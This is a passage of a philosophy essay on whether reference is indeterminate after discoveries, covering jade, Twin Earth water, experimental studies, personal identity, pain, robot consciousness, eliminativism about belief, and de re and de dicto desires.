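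This also gives people a motive to cheat. Take the man who asked his sons to place real jade in his tomb, before traders brought jadeite to the city. If the sons own a warehouse of jadeite, they can save money by persuading the city to call it jade. Jackman can reply that greed is not the right kind of reason for a change, so the new usage would not apply retroactively to their father's request. But on LaPorte's account, the craftsmen could reasonably have either counted jadeite as jade or excluded it, so the sons can find respectable arguments for including it and repeat those out of greed.

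The same problem arises on a larger scale with conceptual engineering, the deliberate attempt to improve the concepts people use. Jackman's *Construction and continuity* is subtitled "conceptual engineering without conceptual change". If campaigners can reform a word without changing its meaning, a successful campaign may also determine what was wanted by people who died long before it.

### What turns on the dispute

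If any of these theories is true of "mother", what Edith cared about was settled all along, though she may be wrong about what it was. It makes sense for her to wonder which woman her value favours, and to put off an irreversible decision while she tries to find out. If she leaves the child with the wrong woman, she has made a mistake she could later regret.

What she should investigate depends on which theory is true. An externalist would tell her to find out in the laboratory what the mothers she knew had in common. A magnetist would ask her to compare the two relations and judge which one marks the deeper division in nature. An epistemicist would say that she is ignorant in the ordinary sense but can't expect any inquiry to locate the boundary, so she has to choose under permanent uncertainty. The temporal externalist's advice depends on whether the future is already fixed. If it is, there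 is already an answer, but she can only wait to learn it. If the future is open, there is no answer yet, and for now she has no more to discover than if there were a gap.

Edith needn't accept the same theory for every word. If someone invented a better test for gold, the widow would have good reason to have her ring tested again, because gold has a hidden nature and she could be wrong about whether her ring has it. But Edith already knows the biological facts about Ada and Beth, so a better test may not reveal anything more about how "mother" applies to them.

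## Experiments on how people apply words after a discovery

Philosophers who think reference was settled all along often appeal to what people would say. Putnam imagined scientists finding that all cats are robots controlled from Mars, and predicted that we would go on calling them cats. Kripke thought that if gold turned out not to be a metal, no newspaper would announce that gold does not exist. Psychologists and philosophers have since told volunteers stories like these and recorded their answers. If nearly everyone answered as Putnam and Kripke expected, that would be some evidence that speakers treat the new cases as already settled.

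### Whether composition decides what counts as water

If people apply "water" by composition, the liquids they call water should contain more H₂O than the liquids they don't. Malt (1994), in *Water is Not H2O*, tested this by asking students to estimate how much H₂O various liquids contain. Her four experiments, with 159 undergraduates, did not support the prediction. Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020), in *Water is and is not H2O*, cite two of the students' estimates, 91% H₂O for tea and 83% for salt water, though salt water is presumably water and tea is not. A mistake about chemistry doesn't explain this result, because the students ranked the two liquids correctly, even though both estimates are low. Brewed tea is over 99% water, and seawater is about 96.5%.

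Malt found that neither the presence nor the proportion of H₂O accounted well for which liquids people call water. Students' ratings of how similar the liquids were suggested that use, location and source matter too. Their judgements about which sentences were acceptable suggested that "water" has a strict sense tied to composition and a more general one that covers mixtures.

A newer study, *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, compares laypeople with chemists and reports partial support among the chemists for the view that people treat H₂O as the essence of water. Laypeople also know that water is H₂O, but this probably matters less to them when they use the word "water".

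Tea and salt water are both mostly H₂O, whereas the liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth contains none. Tobia and colleagues recruited 600 people online. Some of them read about such a liquid, or about a lookalike of gold or of tigers, and the rest read about things that had neither the inner nature nor the appearance of the familiar kind. Everyone chose one of three answers, and the 391 people who passed two comprehension questions answered as follows:

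| Thing without the usual inner nature | In one sense it is, in another it is not | It is | It is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Looks like gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Looks like a tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Does not look like water | 15% | 4% | 81% |
| Does not look like gold | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| Does not look like a tiger | 25% | 0% | 75% |

Appearance made a difference, so participants did not go by inner nature alone. Only a quarter of them agreed with most philosophers who discuss Twin Earth that the liquid is simply not water. In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the "in one sense" answer separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). For the lookalikes, they gave an average of 4.73 to the claim that there is a sense in which the thing belongs to the kind, and 4.39 to the claim that there is a sense in which it does not. Both averages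 are slightly above the midpoint of 4.

According to Devitt and Porter's *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021), Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2020) got results closer to Putnam's prediction. Their participants would not apply five familiar kind words to lookalikes with a different deep structure. The researchers also tested the reverse case, a planet where H₂O occurs as lumps of a greenish mineral that stays solid up to about 800 °C. They concluded that a sample must also have some of the usual observable properties to belong to the kind. Devitt and Porter reply that a substance that behaves so differently probably lacks the full inner nature of water, even if its formula is H₂O. People who deny that the mineral is water could therefore still be going by inner nature. An animal would make a better test, because participants can easily believe that an unusual environment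 has changed only how a tiger looks.

### Accepting a claim and its denial

Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996), in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, told 28 students in London Putnam's story about cats, along with similar stories about water, tigers, gold, bronze, lemons and oaks. In one version all cats turn out to be robots, and in another only a pet called Tibby does. The students then judged several statements true or false, including that Tibby is a cat but people had been mistaken in thinking her a mammal, and that "Tibby is not a cat, though she is a robot controlled from Mars".

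When the discovery concerned the whole kind, students accepted statements like the first 87% of the time, much as Putnam predicted, but they also accepted statements like the second 38% of the time. In 31% of cases, a student gave the same answer to both statements. The figure was 15% when the researchers repeated the experiment with 37 other students and put the stories in random order. Students contradicted themselves much less often, in 4% and 7% of cases, when they judged the plain sentences "Cats do exist" and "Cats do not exist".

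Some of the apparent contradictions may come from the wording. Being a robot is a reason for thinking that Tibby is not a cat, so the word "though" is out of place in the second statement, and a student might have rejected it for that reason. The wording can't explain why other students accepted both statements. In the second experiment, 27 of the 37 students said it was inconsistent to accept both statements or to reject both, yet Braisby and colleagues found no sign that these students contradicted themselves less than the rest.

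Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016), in *Ambiguous Reference*, defend the view that a word for a kind of thing can apply either to whatever fits the associated description or to the kind that people had encountered when they introduced the word, depending on the conversation. One of their stories is about the catoblepas, which medieval writers described as an animal like a bull with a very heavy head. No animal fits the description, but the description arose from sightings of wildebeest. One can conclude that catoblepas never existed, or that they were wildebeest and the writers described them wrongly. Philosophers face a similar choice when they ask whether the failure of a theory of the mind would show that there are no beliefs.

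Some of the participants seemed to contradict themselves here too. Devitt and Porter suspected that the questions were to blame, because a person who only has to say "true" or "false" is judging somebody else's words. They rewrote the story and first asked people to say in their own words what a history of science textbook should say about catoblepas. They hoped to find that people use the word for wildebeest. When the answers turned out to be split, they went on to try several other tasks:

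| Task | Participants | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Write what a textbook should say | 80 | 30 treated catoblepas as real, 23 as non-existent, 27 were unclear or irrelevant |
| Judge only that catoblepas were real but falsely described | 38 | 34 said "true" |
| Judge only that catoblepas did not really exist | 40 | 33 said "true" |
| Judge both statements, one after the other | 62 | 31 gave both the same verdict |
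| Select whichever statements are true from a list of the two | 40 | 22 chose only "real", 16 only "did not exist", 2 chose both |

People who saw only one statement mostly agreed with it, whichever it was, and their average confidence was above 8 out of 10. The order of the statements affected people who judged both. Of the 31 people who first judged the statement that catoblepas did not exist, 24 said it was true. Of another 31 who judged it after the statement that catoblepas were real, 15 said it was true. The groups are small, but we would expect this drop if people behave like Edwin, who kept calling the plane an ave because he had already started to.

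### How the purpose of a question affects the answer

Tobia and colleagues also tested whether people answer differently when they know what the classification is for. Some of the 456 participants read that a university had to provide students with water for a practical science test, and others read that a town forbade residents to make pools of water without approval. Participants were more willing to count the Twin Earth liquid as water under the town's rule than under the university's.

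The researchers then gave a more realistic story, about salmon with modified genes, to 150 people online and 193 graduate students, mostly from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. Both groups were more willing to call the fish salmon when it was for sale at a farmers' market than when it was for use in a laboratory. The effects were modest across the three experiments, with the setting accounting for roughly 4% to 7% of the variation in ratings. The salmon story may also have prompted the result. It includes a laboratory report that the modified fish belong to a different scientific category and that this doesn't matter for any other purpose, so readers could simply have followed the report.

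If the effect is real, Edith may only have been applying the standard that suited a question about inherited disease when she agreed with the doctor that Ada was the mother.

### Explaining the divided answers

At least four things could produce split or inconsistent answers. There may be no fact about whether the word applies. The word may have two senses. One answer may be correct, with some people getting it wrong. Or participants may have answered carelessly. These explanations lead us to expect somewhat different behaviour:

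| Explanation | When someone judges both statements | When someone can answer "in one sense" | When the purpose changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fact settles the case | may accept both, one or neither | may choose it to express doubt | may decide differently |
| The word has two senses | may accept both, and can explain the difference | tends to choose it | switches sense in a predictable direction |
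| One answer is correct | usually accepts only one | tends to avoid it | usually gives the same answer |
| Carelessness | answers haphazardly | chooses it as often for any object | shows no regular pattern |

Carelessness can't explain most of the pattern in Tobia and colleagues' results. They excluded the third of participants who failed the comprehension questions, and the rest chose the "in one sense" answer far more often for lookalikes. The graduate students all passed a comprehension check too, but they took part only in the salmon experiment.

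The catoblepas results are harder to trust. Devitt and Porter argue that their own test was faulty because the word was new to participants and had no established meaning in their language, so they had to guess what the experimenters meant by it. For future studies, Devitt and Porter recommend familiar words and realistic stories, and they warn against assuming that all words for kinds work alike. When a biologist uses "echidna", it may refer to whatever shares the animals' underlying nature, while "predator" may apply to anything that fits a description.

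The "in one sense" answers and the effects of purpose give some support to the hypothesis that words for kinds are ambiguous. But in an earlier experiment Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja (2009) let people answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", and only 17% did, according to Devitt and Porter. The longer sentence that Tobia and colleagues offered may have appealed to people who merely felt unsure. They suggest checking this by asking about a man who is 5 feet 11 inches tall. "Tall" presumably doesn't have two senses, so if people agree that he is tall in one sense and not in another, they may be using the phrase for any borderline case.

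Tobia and colleagues doubt that participants meant only that the liquid is water in a loose, non-literal sense, because people answer similarly about a mother who looks after her children only to seem caring. In an earlier study by Knobe, Prasada and Newman, participants agreed both that there is a sense in which she is clearly a mother and that ultimately she is not a mother at all. Nobody would say that she is a mother only loosely speaking. This is some evidence that "mother" has more than one literal sense, but the contrast is between having the role and living up to it. It may not distinguish Ada from Beth, since both might love the child.

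*Fake gnus!* (2021), a reply to Nichols and colleagues, denies that any of these experiments favours ambiguity. It also quotes a test for ambiguity from Kripke. "Bank" is ambiguous, so we expect other languages to have separate words for a riverside and a financial institution. If it would surprise us to find a language with one word for H₂O and another for anything that looks and tastes like it, we probably think of "water" as having a single meaning. The test works less well when two senses are closely related. "Book" can mean a physical volume or the work printed in it, and since "paper" and "composition" have a similar pair of senses, other languages might well use one word for both too.

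Devitt and Porter's more damaging objection is that a word is ambiguous only if speakers regularly use it in each of its senses, and people who say "water" don't seem to mean H₂O on some occasions and any similar liquid on others. Their participants' explanations showed no awareness of two meanings either. Nichols and colleagues themselves point out that "There is water in the Hoover Dam" is true on both readings, so a speaker may not determinately intend one rather than the other. They regard this as harmless, but if it is true of nearly everything people said before a discovery, it is hard to see why "water" had two meanings rather than one incomplete meaning.

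Devitt and Porter think it more plausible that many everyday kind words have a single meaning with two parts, one descriptive and one tied to the kind people have encountered. On this view, when the two parts conflict, there is no fact about whether the word applies. In two experiments reported in *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference*, Genone and Lombrozo (2012) also found that both sorts of information affect people's judgements. The single-meaning view fits Haukioja and colleagues' finding that people become gradually more willing to apply a word as a sample becomes more similar to the standard ones. But it doesn't explain why people would be so confident if they thought the case was unsettled.

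An epistemicist can accept all these results and say that the word had a boundary which participants could not locate. The participants' confidence would then be misplaced, and the split in their answers would show only how they guessed. Better stories and larger samples would not help to decide between this view and indeterminacy, because on both views people can know all the non-linguistic facts and still disagree.

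### What the answers can reveal about earlier use

The dispute is about what earlier use of the word had fixed, but every participant answered after hearing about the discovery, so even unanimous answers might mislead us. If every Druid had first seen the plane in the air, a survey would find that they all called it an ave. This would not show that "ave" had always meant "flying thing", because they would all have said the plane was not an ave if they had first seen it on the ground.

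Divided answers also don't show that it was unsettled what a word applied to. If externalists are right, the local liquid determined what "water" applied to in 1750, however people might have judged the Twin Earth case. Braisby and colleagues concede that no psychological evidence could refute the claim that natural kinds have essences. They claim only to have shown that people don't share the intuitions that Kripke and Putnam relied on. *Fake gnus!* similarly distinguishes how speakers find out which kind a word refers to from what makes it refer to that kind, and treats Genone and Lombrozo's experiments as being about the first.

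The participants also differ from the speakers whose words are in dispute. Students in the 1990s had learned at school that water is H₂O, unlike a cook in 1800. People today have heard about surrogacy for decades, so their answers to a survey about Ada and Beth would partly reflect what they have picked up from courts and newspapers. To learn about Edith's generation, someone would have had to describe embryo transfer to people in 1950, when it was still hypothetical. The word "mother" was familiar and the case would have been easy to understand, so the study would have met most of Devitt and Porter's conditions. If people had favoured the same woman whatever the order of the cases, the wording and the purpose of the question, this would be good evidence that they were already disposed to apply "mother" to her. A philosopher would still have to argue that such a disposition is enough to determine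 what the word applied to.

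## Survival, pain and belief under reductive accounts of the mind

Edith can accept that nothing settles whether Ada or Beth is the mother, because she can still know everything else about both women. Such a gap is harder to accept in one's own future. People who hear that somebody will suffer tomorrow want to know whether they will be that person, and they expect an answer to exist, as they do when they ask whether an injured creature is in pain. But on a reductive account of the mind, facts about persons and experiences consist in facts about bodies, brains and the relations between mental states, and no soul or other further fact settles what these leave open.

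### One procedure, described twice

Bernard Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, described one procedure in two ways that lead to opposite conclusions about who suffers. (He is not the Williams who wrote about choosing under indeterminacy.) Two people, A and B, enter a machine that transfers the information in each brain to the other. The person who leaves in A's body has B's memories and character, and vice versa. Before the procedure, the experimenter announces that he will give one of the two people who leave the machine $100,000 and torture the other, and he asks A and B to choose, on purely selfish grounds, who should get which.

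Suppose A wants the money to go to the person in B's body, and B wants it to go to the person in A's body. The experimenter follows B's choice. The person in B's body now complains, because he remembers making A's choice to avoid this torture. The person in A's body remembers making B's choice and is glad he chose wisely. A and B seem to have exchanged bodies, and A seems to have been unlucky in which choice the experimenter followed.

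In the second description, someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that by then you will have forgotten this warning, that you will have lost all your other memories too, and that you will have false ones that match the life of another living person. None of this would comfort you, and you would fear the mental damage as well as the torture.

Williams connects the two descriptions with a series of cases, each of which ends with the torture of the person in A's body:

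1. A loses all his memories.
2. A loses his memories, and his character changes too.
3. A's character changes and he acquires false memories that fit nobody's life.
4. A's new character and memories fit a real person, B.
5. They come from B's brain, by a method that leaves B as he was.
6. They come from B's brain, and A's old character and memories go into B.

The sixth case is the original exchange. A has good reason to fear the torture in the first case, and no later step seems to take that reason away. The last step changes only what happens to B's body. If A has moved into B's body in case 6, then the person in A's body is no longer A. But that person is exactly the same in case 5, so he can't be A there either. A must then have stopped existing earlier in the series, and it is hard to believe that amnesia alone destroyed him.

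In the first description, readers view both people from outside, which favours memory and character, while in the second they imagine the future from inside, which favours the body. According to Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the self and the future*, much of the later discussion has been about what to make of this contrast. Like Edwin with his aeroplane, readers of either description reach a confident verdict that they would not have reached from the other.

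### Two candidates for being the same person

Sider (2001), in *Criteria of personal identity and the limits of conceptual analysis*, proposes that neither description is the correct one. He assumes, as reference magnetists do, that a word means whichever candidate best combines fit with naturalness. Two candidates for what we mean by a person's survival are the continuity of the body and the continuity of memory and character. Sider argues that they tie on both fit and naturalness.

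Bodily and psychological continuity fit usage equally well because the body and the mind almost always continue together, and when they don't, people talk both ways. We say that Grandpa is gone, and also that he is there in the casket. We say that Jack isn't the same person since the cult brainwashed him. A teacher can make students take this back by asking whether Jack, then, was never a boy, but Sider suspects that this only pushes them into the bodily way of talking. Neither candidate is more natural, since neither matches a division in physics. Preferring one would be like saying that Victorian houses form a more natural kind than Tudor ones. Sider also considers a third candidate, on which a person survives if either the body or the mind continues. It is slightly less natural, and it conflicts with what people deny, since readers who fear for A's body in the second description also think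 that A will *not* be the person in B's body.

If Sider is right, each candidate supplies a sharpening:

| Claim | Bodily sharpening | Psychological sharpening | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| In case 5, A survives | true | false | indeterminate |
| In case 6, A survives | true | true | determinately true |
| In case 6, A suffers the torture | true | false | indeterminate |
| In case 6, exactly one of A and B suffers the torture | true | true | determinately true |

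So A has no reason to fear death in case 6, although there is no fact about which body he will have. In case 5, it is indeterminate whether he survives.

Sider's argument depends on what sort of thing a person is. Many philosophers think a person is spread out in time as a road is spread out in space, with a different part at each moment. If so, the parts that belong to one continuing body make up one object, the parts that belong to one continuing mind make up another, and we only have to ask which of them the word "person" picks out. But suppose people have no parts of this kind and two things can never occupy the same place at the same time. Then there is only one person-shaped thing in A's chair, and there is a fact about whether it would survive the loss of its memories, even if nobody could discover that fact. Souls would also give the question an answer, but rejecting souls is not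 enough to make survival indeterminate. Sider offers his claim about usage tentatively, because a new thought experiment might break the tie.

Williams had already considered the advice not to push a concept beyond its limits. He thought it might satisfy an observer but would not help A decide how to feel about the pain. If A knows that one of five people will get hurt, he can fear that it will be him and hope that it won't, because one or the other will turn out to be true, which never happens in an indeterminate case. If A imagines feeling the pain, he has assumed that it will be his, and if he refuses to imagine feeling it, he has assumed that it won't.

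Williams rejects the suggestion that A could feel something in between, as people do when a keepsake has changed so much that they can't tell whether it is still the same object. He argues that someone who feels this way about the future sufferer has already treated him as somebody else. He thinks settling the matter by convention is even worse. Lawyers have to assign a disputed property to somebody, much as the court had to in *Johnson v. Calvert*, but A can't stop fearing a pain just because other people have a good reason to call someone else "A".

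This shows that A can't picture an unsettled outcome, but the outcome may still be unsettled, because there may be no way to imagine a future that is neither his nor someone else's. Williams didn't claim to have proved that the outcome is settled. He was still unsure at the end which choice would be wise, though he leaned towards passing the pain to the person in B's body. Fear can't settle the question either because, as Sider observes, it changes with how the case is described, just as judgements about identity do.

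### Whether identity was what mattered

Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in survival. He imagined that surgeons put each half of your brain into a different body, and that two people wake up with your memories and character. You can't be both of them, because they are two people, and you have no better claim to be one than the other. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, you would have counted that as living on, and a second success can hardly make the outcome as bad as death. Parfit concluded that you should care instead whether someone in the future will be connected to you by memory, intention and character, which is a matter of degree. Once you know how strong the connection will be, he thought, the question whether that person will be you may be empty, and you lose nothing by leaving it unanswered.

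Mark Johnston defended ordinary concern against this conclusion. People care about themselves, their friends and their families directly, not because of a theory about souls that a philosopher could refute. Parfit also reasoned that if identity consists only in facts about brains and bodies, it can matter only if those facts do. Johnston objected that if people consist of particles, and no fact about a particle matters, the same reasoning would imply that nothing about people matters. He allowed that someone facing division could reasonably extend her self-concern to both of the resulting people. But he thought that a response to such a strange case was a poor guide to what people should care about in ordinary life.

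Johnston's reply preserves the ordinary value of survival but does not settle Williams's cases. Someone who wanted to go on living, and had never heard of such machines, can still claim to have wanted what people normally have, a living body with a continuing mind. Being shot dead would have frustrated that wish on either sharpening. She can't also claim to have wanted her memories to continue whatever happened to her body, unless something else about her supports that claim. For instance, if she had hoped for a life after death in a different body, she would already have distinguished her mind's survival from her body's and shown which she preferred.

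### Pain without its usual causes, or without a brain like ours

The features we associate with pain can also occur without one another. In his 1980 essay "Mad Pain and Martian Pain", David Lewis imagined a man whose pain is caused by exercise on an empty stomach. It makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to stop it. Lewis also imagined a Martian who hates being pinched and tries to escape, as we would, but who has a hydraulic system instead of a brain like ours. When someone pinches him, cavities in his feet inflate. In *Mad Pain, Martian Pain*, Alter, Howell and Kind present the two cases as a puzzle for physicalists, who have to explain how both creatures could be in pain.

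Functionalists say pain is whatever state plays a certain causal role, such as being caused by injury and making us wince. They can account for the Martian but not the madman. Identity theorists say pain is a particular state of the nervous system, which fits the madman but not the Martian. Lewis combined the two views by saying that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that plays the role of pain *in the appropriate population*. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays this role in other humans. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) concludes more generally that we can't work out someone's mental states from the facts about him alone, unless he is the only one of his kind.

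Schwitzgebel's blog post *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) lists Lewis's four criteria for choosing the population. It should perhaps be our own, since "pain" is our word. It should include the creature in question, the creature should preferably not be exceptional in it, and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. Most of these criteria favour Martians for the Martian and humans for the madman. But under these criteria, one could apparently relieve a madman's pain without touching him, by killing enough other people to change which population is appropriate.

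The criteria can also conflict. Lewis imagined a small group of humans in whom the state that plays the role of pain for the rest of us plays the role of thirst. If one of them is in that state, we could treat him as a madman in pain or as a kind of Martian who is thirsty, and Lewis thought there might be no way to decide. Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, raises the same difficulty about a Martian who is also mad, arguing that three populations are equally good candidates for the appropriate one.

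Lewis (1983) insists in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* that to have pain and to feel pain "are one and the same". So if it is indeterminate whether the man is in pain or thirsty, it is also indeterminate whether he hurts. We therefore can't treat this as just a problem about classification, as we could with most words.

### Concepts formed from one's own experience

David Papineau argues in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?* that we can't avoid the problem by thinking of pain simply as *this* feeling, without regard to its causal role. He calls such ideas phenomenal concepts. A person forms one by having or recalling an experience and thinking "that experience", much as quotation marks let us refer to a word by displaying it. Papineau is a materialist, so he believes the concept must refer to some material property. Scientists can look for that property by finding what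 is present in the brain whenever people report pain and absent whenever they deny it.

This method can rule out many candidates, and it sometimes produces surprising results. Patients who take morphine for an existing pain may report that they still feel it but that it no longer bothers them, which makes them somewhat like Lewis's madman. But suppose scientists find a physical property P that matches people's reports perfectly. P will come with a structural property S, a pattern of causes and effects that other materials could also realise. S will match the reports just as well, since P and S always occur together in humans.

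Papineau imagines a "silicon doppelganger" that has S but not P. A pinprick hurts the doppelganger if pain is S, but not if pain is P. Asking it whether it hurts won't settle the question, because a creature with our structure will say "I am in pain" in either case. We can trust the reports of other humans only because they are physically like us. Papineau says that if men and women turned out to have different neurons for pain arranged in the same pattern, women could no longer take men's reports at face value.

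He concludes that phenomenal concepts are vague, not that there is a hidden fact about the doppelganger. In his view, nothing about how we form these concepts determines whether they refer to P or S. This resembles the qua problem for the women in Edith's street, who each belonged to several kinds, except that here the sample is the thinker's own experience.

*Vagueness, phenomenal concepts and mind-brain identity* (2004) examines whether Papineau can consistently hold that every phenomenal property is identical to some material property and that phenomenal concepts are vague. A supervaluationist can hold both, because "pain is some material property" can be true on every sharpening even if neither "pain is P" nor "pain is S" is, where P and S are candidate material properties. In the same way, a child can have exactly one mother though no woman is determinately that mother. But this doesn't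 show that phenomenal concepts are vague, and *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) concludes that Papineau's argument fails to establish that they are.

Hilary Putnam had reached a similar conclusion decades earlier. Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, imagines a robot called Oscar whose states are related to one another, and to what he senses and does, as the states of a human mind are. Putnam examines several arguments for and against Oscar being conscious and finds that none works. He then considers the view that Oscar may or may not be conscious and that we can never know. He objects by imagining that robots like Oscar build their own robots and ask whether those are conscious. We would think that the first robots already had all the information they needed and were looking for a further property that needn't exist. Putnam thinks we are in the same position with Oscar.

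The question of whether robots are conscious therefore "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". We decide it by choosing whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community, and until we choose, the claim that they are conscious is neither true nor false. Putnam would include them, because he thinks discriminating between soft and hard bodies is as silly as discriminating between skin colours. A commentator at the same symposium thought him "too ready to give robots the vote".

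Bernard Williams's complaint about convention is even more pressing here. If a community votes to exclude Oscar and someone then damages him, the vote can't make it true that he feels no pain. Putnam could reply that this assumes there was already a fact about whether Oscar feels pain, which Putnam denies. To answer Putnam, one needs a reason to think such facts always exist.

### Whether consciousness has borderline cases

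Some philosophers think consciousness can't have borderline cases, because they can't conceive of a creature that is neither conscious nor not conscious. They accept that a man may be neither bald nor not bald, but think there must either be something it is like to be a bat, however dim, or nothing. Michael Tye argued along these lines in 2021 that the usual examples of borderline consciousness fail. A person who wakes up groggy is still having an experience, he thought, even if it is a groggy one. Someone who listens to a tone fade away may reach a point where it is unclear whether she hears a very quiet tone or silence. But hearing silence is an experience too, so she is conscious throughout, and only what she experiences is indeterminate.

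Tye saw that this leads to a paradox. Brains develop gradually, in the womb and over evolution, and no single cell or mutation seems important enough to make a brain conscious. He tried to resolve the paradox by supposing that fundamental particles already have a basic ingredient of consciousness, one with no borderline cases, which few materialists will want to accept.

Eric Schwitzgebel replies that Tye asks for the wrong kind of example. To provide one, we would have to remember or imagine what a borderline state is like from inside. But if there is something definite to remember, the state was clearly conscious, not borderline. So we should expect to fail even if borderline cases are common. He adds that the alternatives are hard to believe. Without borderline cases, either everything is conscious, or only a few sophisticated creatures like us are, or consciousness appears suddenly somewhere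 along a gradual series.

His reply also weakens Williams's objection about survival, which likewise relies on our inability to imagine an indeterminate experience. The reply shows that introspection can't rule out borderline cases, but not that Oscar or the doppelganger is one. People may hesitate over whether a creature is conscious because they don't know enough about it, and they often expect science to settle the question, though they wouldn't expect it to settle who is bald.

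Suppose a man has always wanted as little pain in the world as possible. He can still claim to have cared about the pain of other people, which counts as pain on every candidate. He can probably say the same about dogs. Speakers treat an injured dog as a clear case of pain, so no admissible sharpening of the public word "pain" excludes dogs. If his concern rests instead on a concept he formed from his own experience, Papineau's argument may leave it uncertain whether his concern covered even dogs, because no dog has ever reported what it feels. He cannot say on either basis that his concern already included the doppelganger or that it already excluded it. For the patients on morphine, he has to ask whether he wanted to stop the feeling or the distress.

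### Whether a false theory leaves any beliefs

Findings about the mind might also show that there are no beliefs at all. Eliminativists think "belief" belongs to an everyday theory of why people act as they do, and that this theory may be as wrong as the theory of witches. In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon gave an example of how this could happen. A woman has two reasons to go to her office, to read her messages and to speak to her assistant, but today she goes only because of the messages. The everyday theory treats beliefs as separate things, so one can cause an action while another plays no part in it. But some models of the brain store all their information across the same set of connections, so no part of the network corresponds to a single belief. If the brain works like that, the everyday theory is wrong about something important.

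Stich had argued for eliminativism in the 1980s, roughly as follows:

1. "Belief" is a term of the everyday theory of the mind.
2. That theory is badly mistaken.
3. So there are no beliefs.

The third step needs an assumption about how wrong a theory can be before its terms refer to nothing. If "belief" refers only to whatever fits most of the theory, it refers to nothing when the theory is wrong enough. On a causal theory of reference, the word could still refer to whatever states people have been talking about all along, however badly they described them. William Lycan made this objection, remarking that we could give up large parts of what we think about beliefs and still be talking about them.

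Stich came to accept that his argument depended on this assumption. At first he thought the remedy was to find the correct theory of reference, but he later concluded that this wouldn't help. There are many ways to relate words to things, and some connect "belief" to brain states while others connect it to nothing. A theory might capture our intuitions about which relation is reference, but it isn't clear why those intuitions should decide what exists. He also found no general rule in the history of science for when people drop a term and when they revise the theory around it. He suspected that the outcome sometimes depended on politics and personalities. This agrees with LaPorte's cases of fish, jade and gemstones, where no single principle explained what speakers decided.

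Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, explain why usage would leave such a choice open. Physicists concluded that caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, does not exist when they found that no fluid flows from hot bodies to cold ones. Astronomers went on believing in stars after they found that no celestial spheres carry them around the Earth. Brown and Papineau think each group could have done the opposite. As with "mother", nobody had needed to decide before the discovery whether being a fluid was part of the concept of caloric. Chemists today needn't decide whether having a nucleus is part of the concept of an atom, since all atoms have one.

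Brown and Papineau apply this to a dispute between two groups of physicalists who agree on all the facts about the brain. Illusionists say that consciousness would have to be non-physical, so it doesn't exist. Their opponents say that it exists and is physical. Brown and Papineau conclude that the two sides differ only over how to make an indeterminate word precise. Illusionists also take painkillers, so someone who wants her toothache to stop has little reason to care which side wins.

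Belief also matters to people's values. Suppose a woman prides herself on never giving her friends a false belief, and then learns that Ramsey, Stich and Garon's description of the brain is correct. If she decides there are no beliefs, she has never broken her rule, but neither has anyone who told a lie. She can still say she cared about not leading her friends onto a rotten bridge by what she told them, or leaving them shocked when they found out the truth. Those harms don't depend on whether the brain stores each belief separately. But if she thought it bad in itself for a friend to hold a false belief, even one that never affected what the friend did or felt, she may find that nothing in the brain determinately corresponds to what she wanted to prevent.

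## What exactly the agent cared about: de re and de dicto readings

How far a discovery unsettles a value depends on what the person originally cared about, as it did for the woman who never wanted to give a friend a false belief. The sentence "Edith wants children to stay with their mother" doesn't specify what Edith cared about. She might have had in mind certain families, a biological tie, whoever people call the mother, or the person who gets up when a child cries at night.

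### Wanting a sloop

The sentence "I want a sloop", which Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, borrows from the philosopher W. V. Quine, can mean two things:

- *de re* ("about the thing"): there is a sloop, and the speaker wants to have that one;
- *de dicto* ("about what is said"): the speaker wants it to be true that she has some sloop or other.

If W stands for "the speaker wants it to be the case that", the two readings differ only in where W comes:

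de re: ∃*x* (*x* is a sloop and W(she has *x*))

de dicto: W(∃*x* (*x* is a sloop and she has *x*))

On the de re reading, she may have seen a boat in the harbour and wanted it without knowing what kind of boat it is. On the de dicto reading, she needs the concept of a sloop, but she could want one even if no sloops were left.

Beliefs have both readings too. Ralph believes de dicto that someone is a spy if he only thinks that there are spies, as most people do, and de re if he believes of a particular person that he is a spy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, which takes this example from Quine, separates three versions of the distinction. The first is grammatical, the second is about which words one can swap without making the sentence false, and the third is about whether the attitude directly concerns the thing itself. How the three relate is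 controversial, but the third matters most for Edith.

The linguist Janet Fodor found a further reading in 1979. Howard, in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*, explains it with the sentence "Jules wants to eat a Big Kahuna burger". Suppose a Big Kahuna burger is any burger with a slice of pineapple and hibiscus sauce. Jules tries one, loves the taste, and craves a burger with that combination, but no particular one. He doesn't think of what he wants as a Big Kahuna burger, perhaps because he never read the menu. The sentence is still true of him, because he has a de re desire for a *kind* of burger. People can therefore care about a property without having a word for it, or while misunderstanding the word they have.

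### Four readings of Edith's wish

Edith's wish has at least four readings:

- On the *people* reading, she wanted particular children to stay with particular women, such as the boy next door with the woman who brings him home from school.
- On the *property* reading, she wanted children to be with whoever has the property that "mother" in fact picked out, whether or not she could have described it.
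- On the *word* reading, she wanted children to be with whoever the word "mother" comes to apply to.
- On the *role* reading, she wanted children to be with whoever does for them what the mothers she knew did for theirs.

The people reading is de re about individuals and the property reading is de re about a property. The other two readings are de dicto because in both, Edith cares about whoever fits a description.

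These readings can conflict even when nobody doubts who the mother is. Suppose a nurse in 1950 accidentally switches two newborn boys, and the hospital finds out five years later. Each boy's genetic mother also gave birth to him, so "mother" applies as clearly as before.

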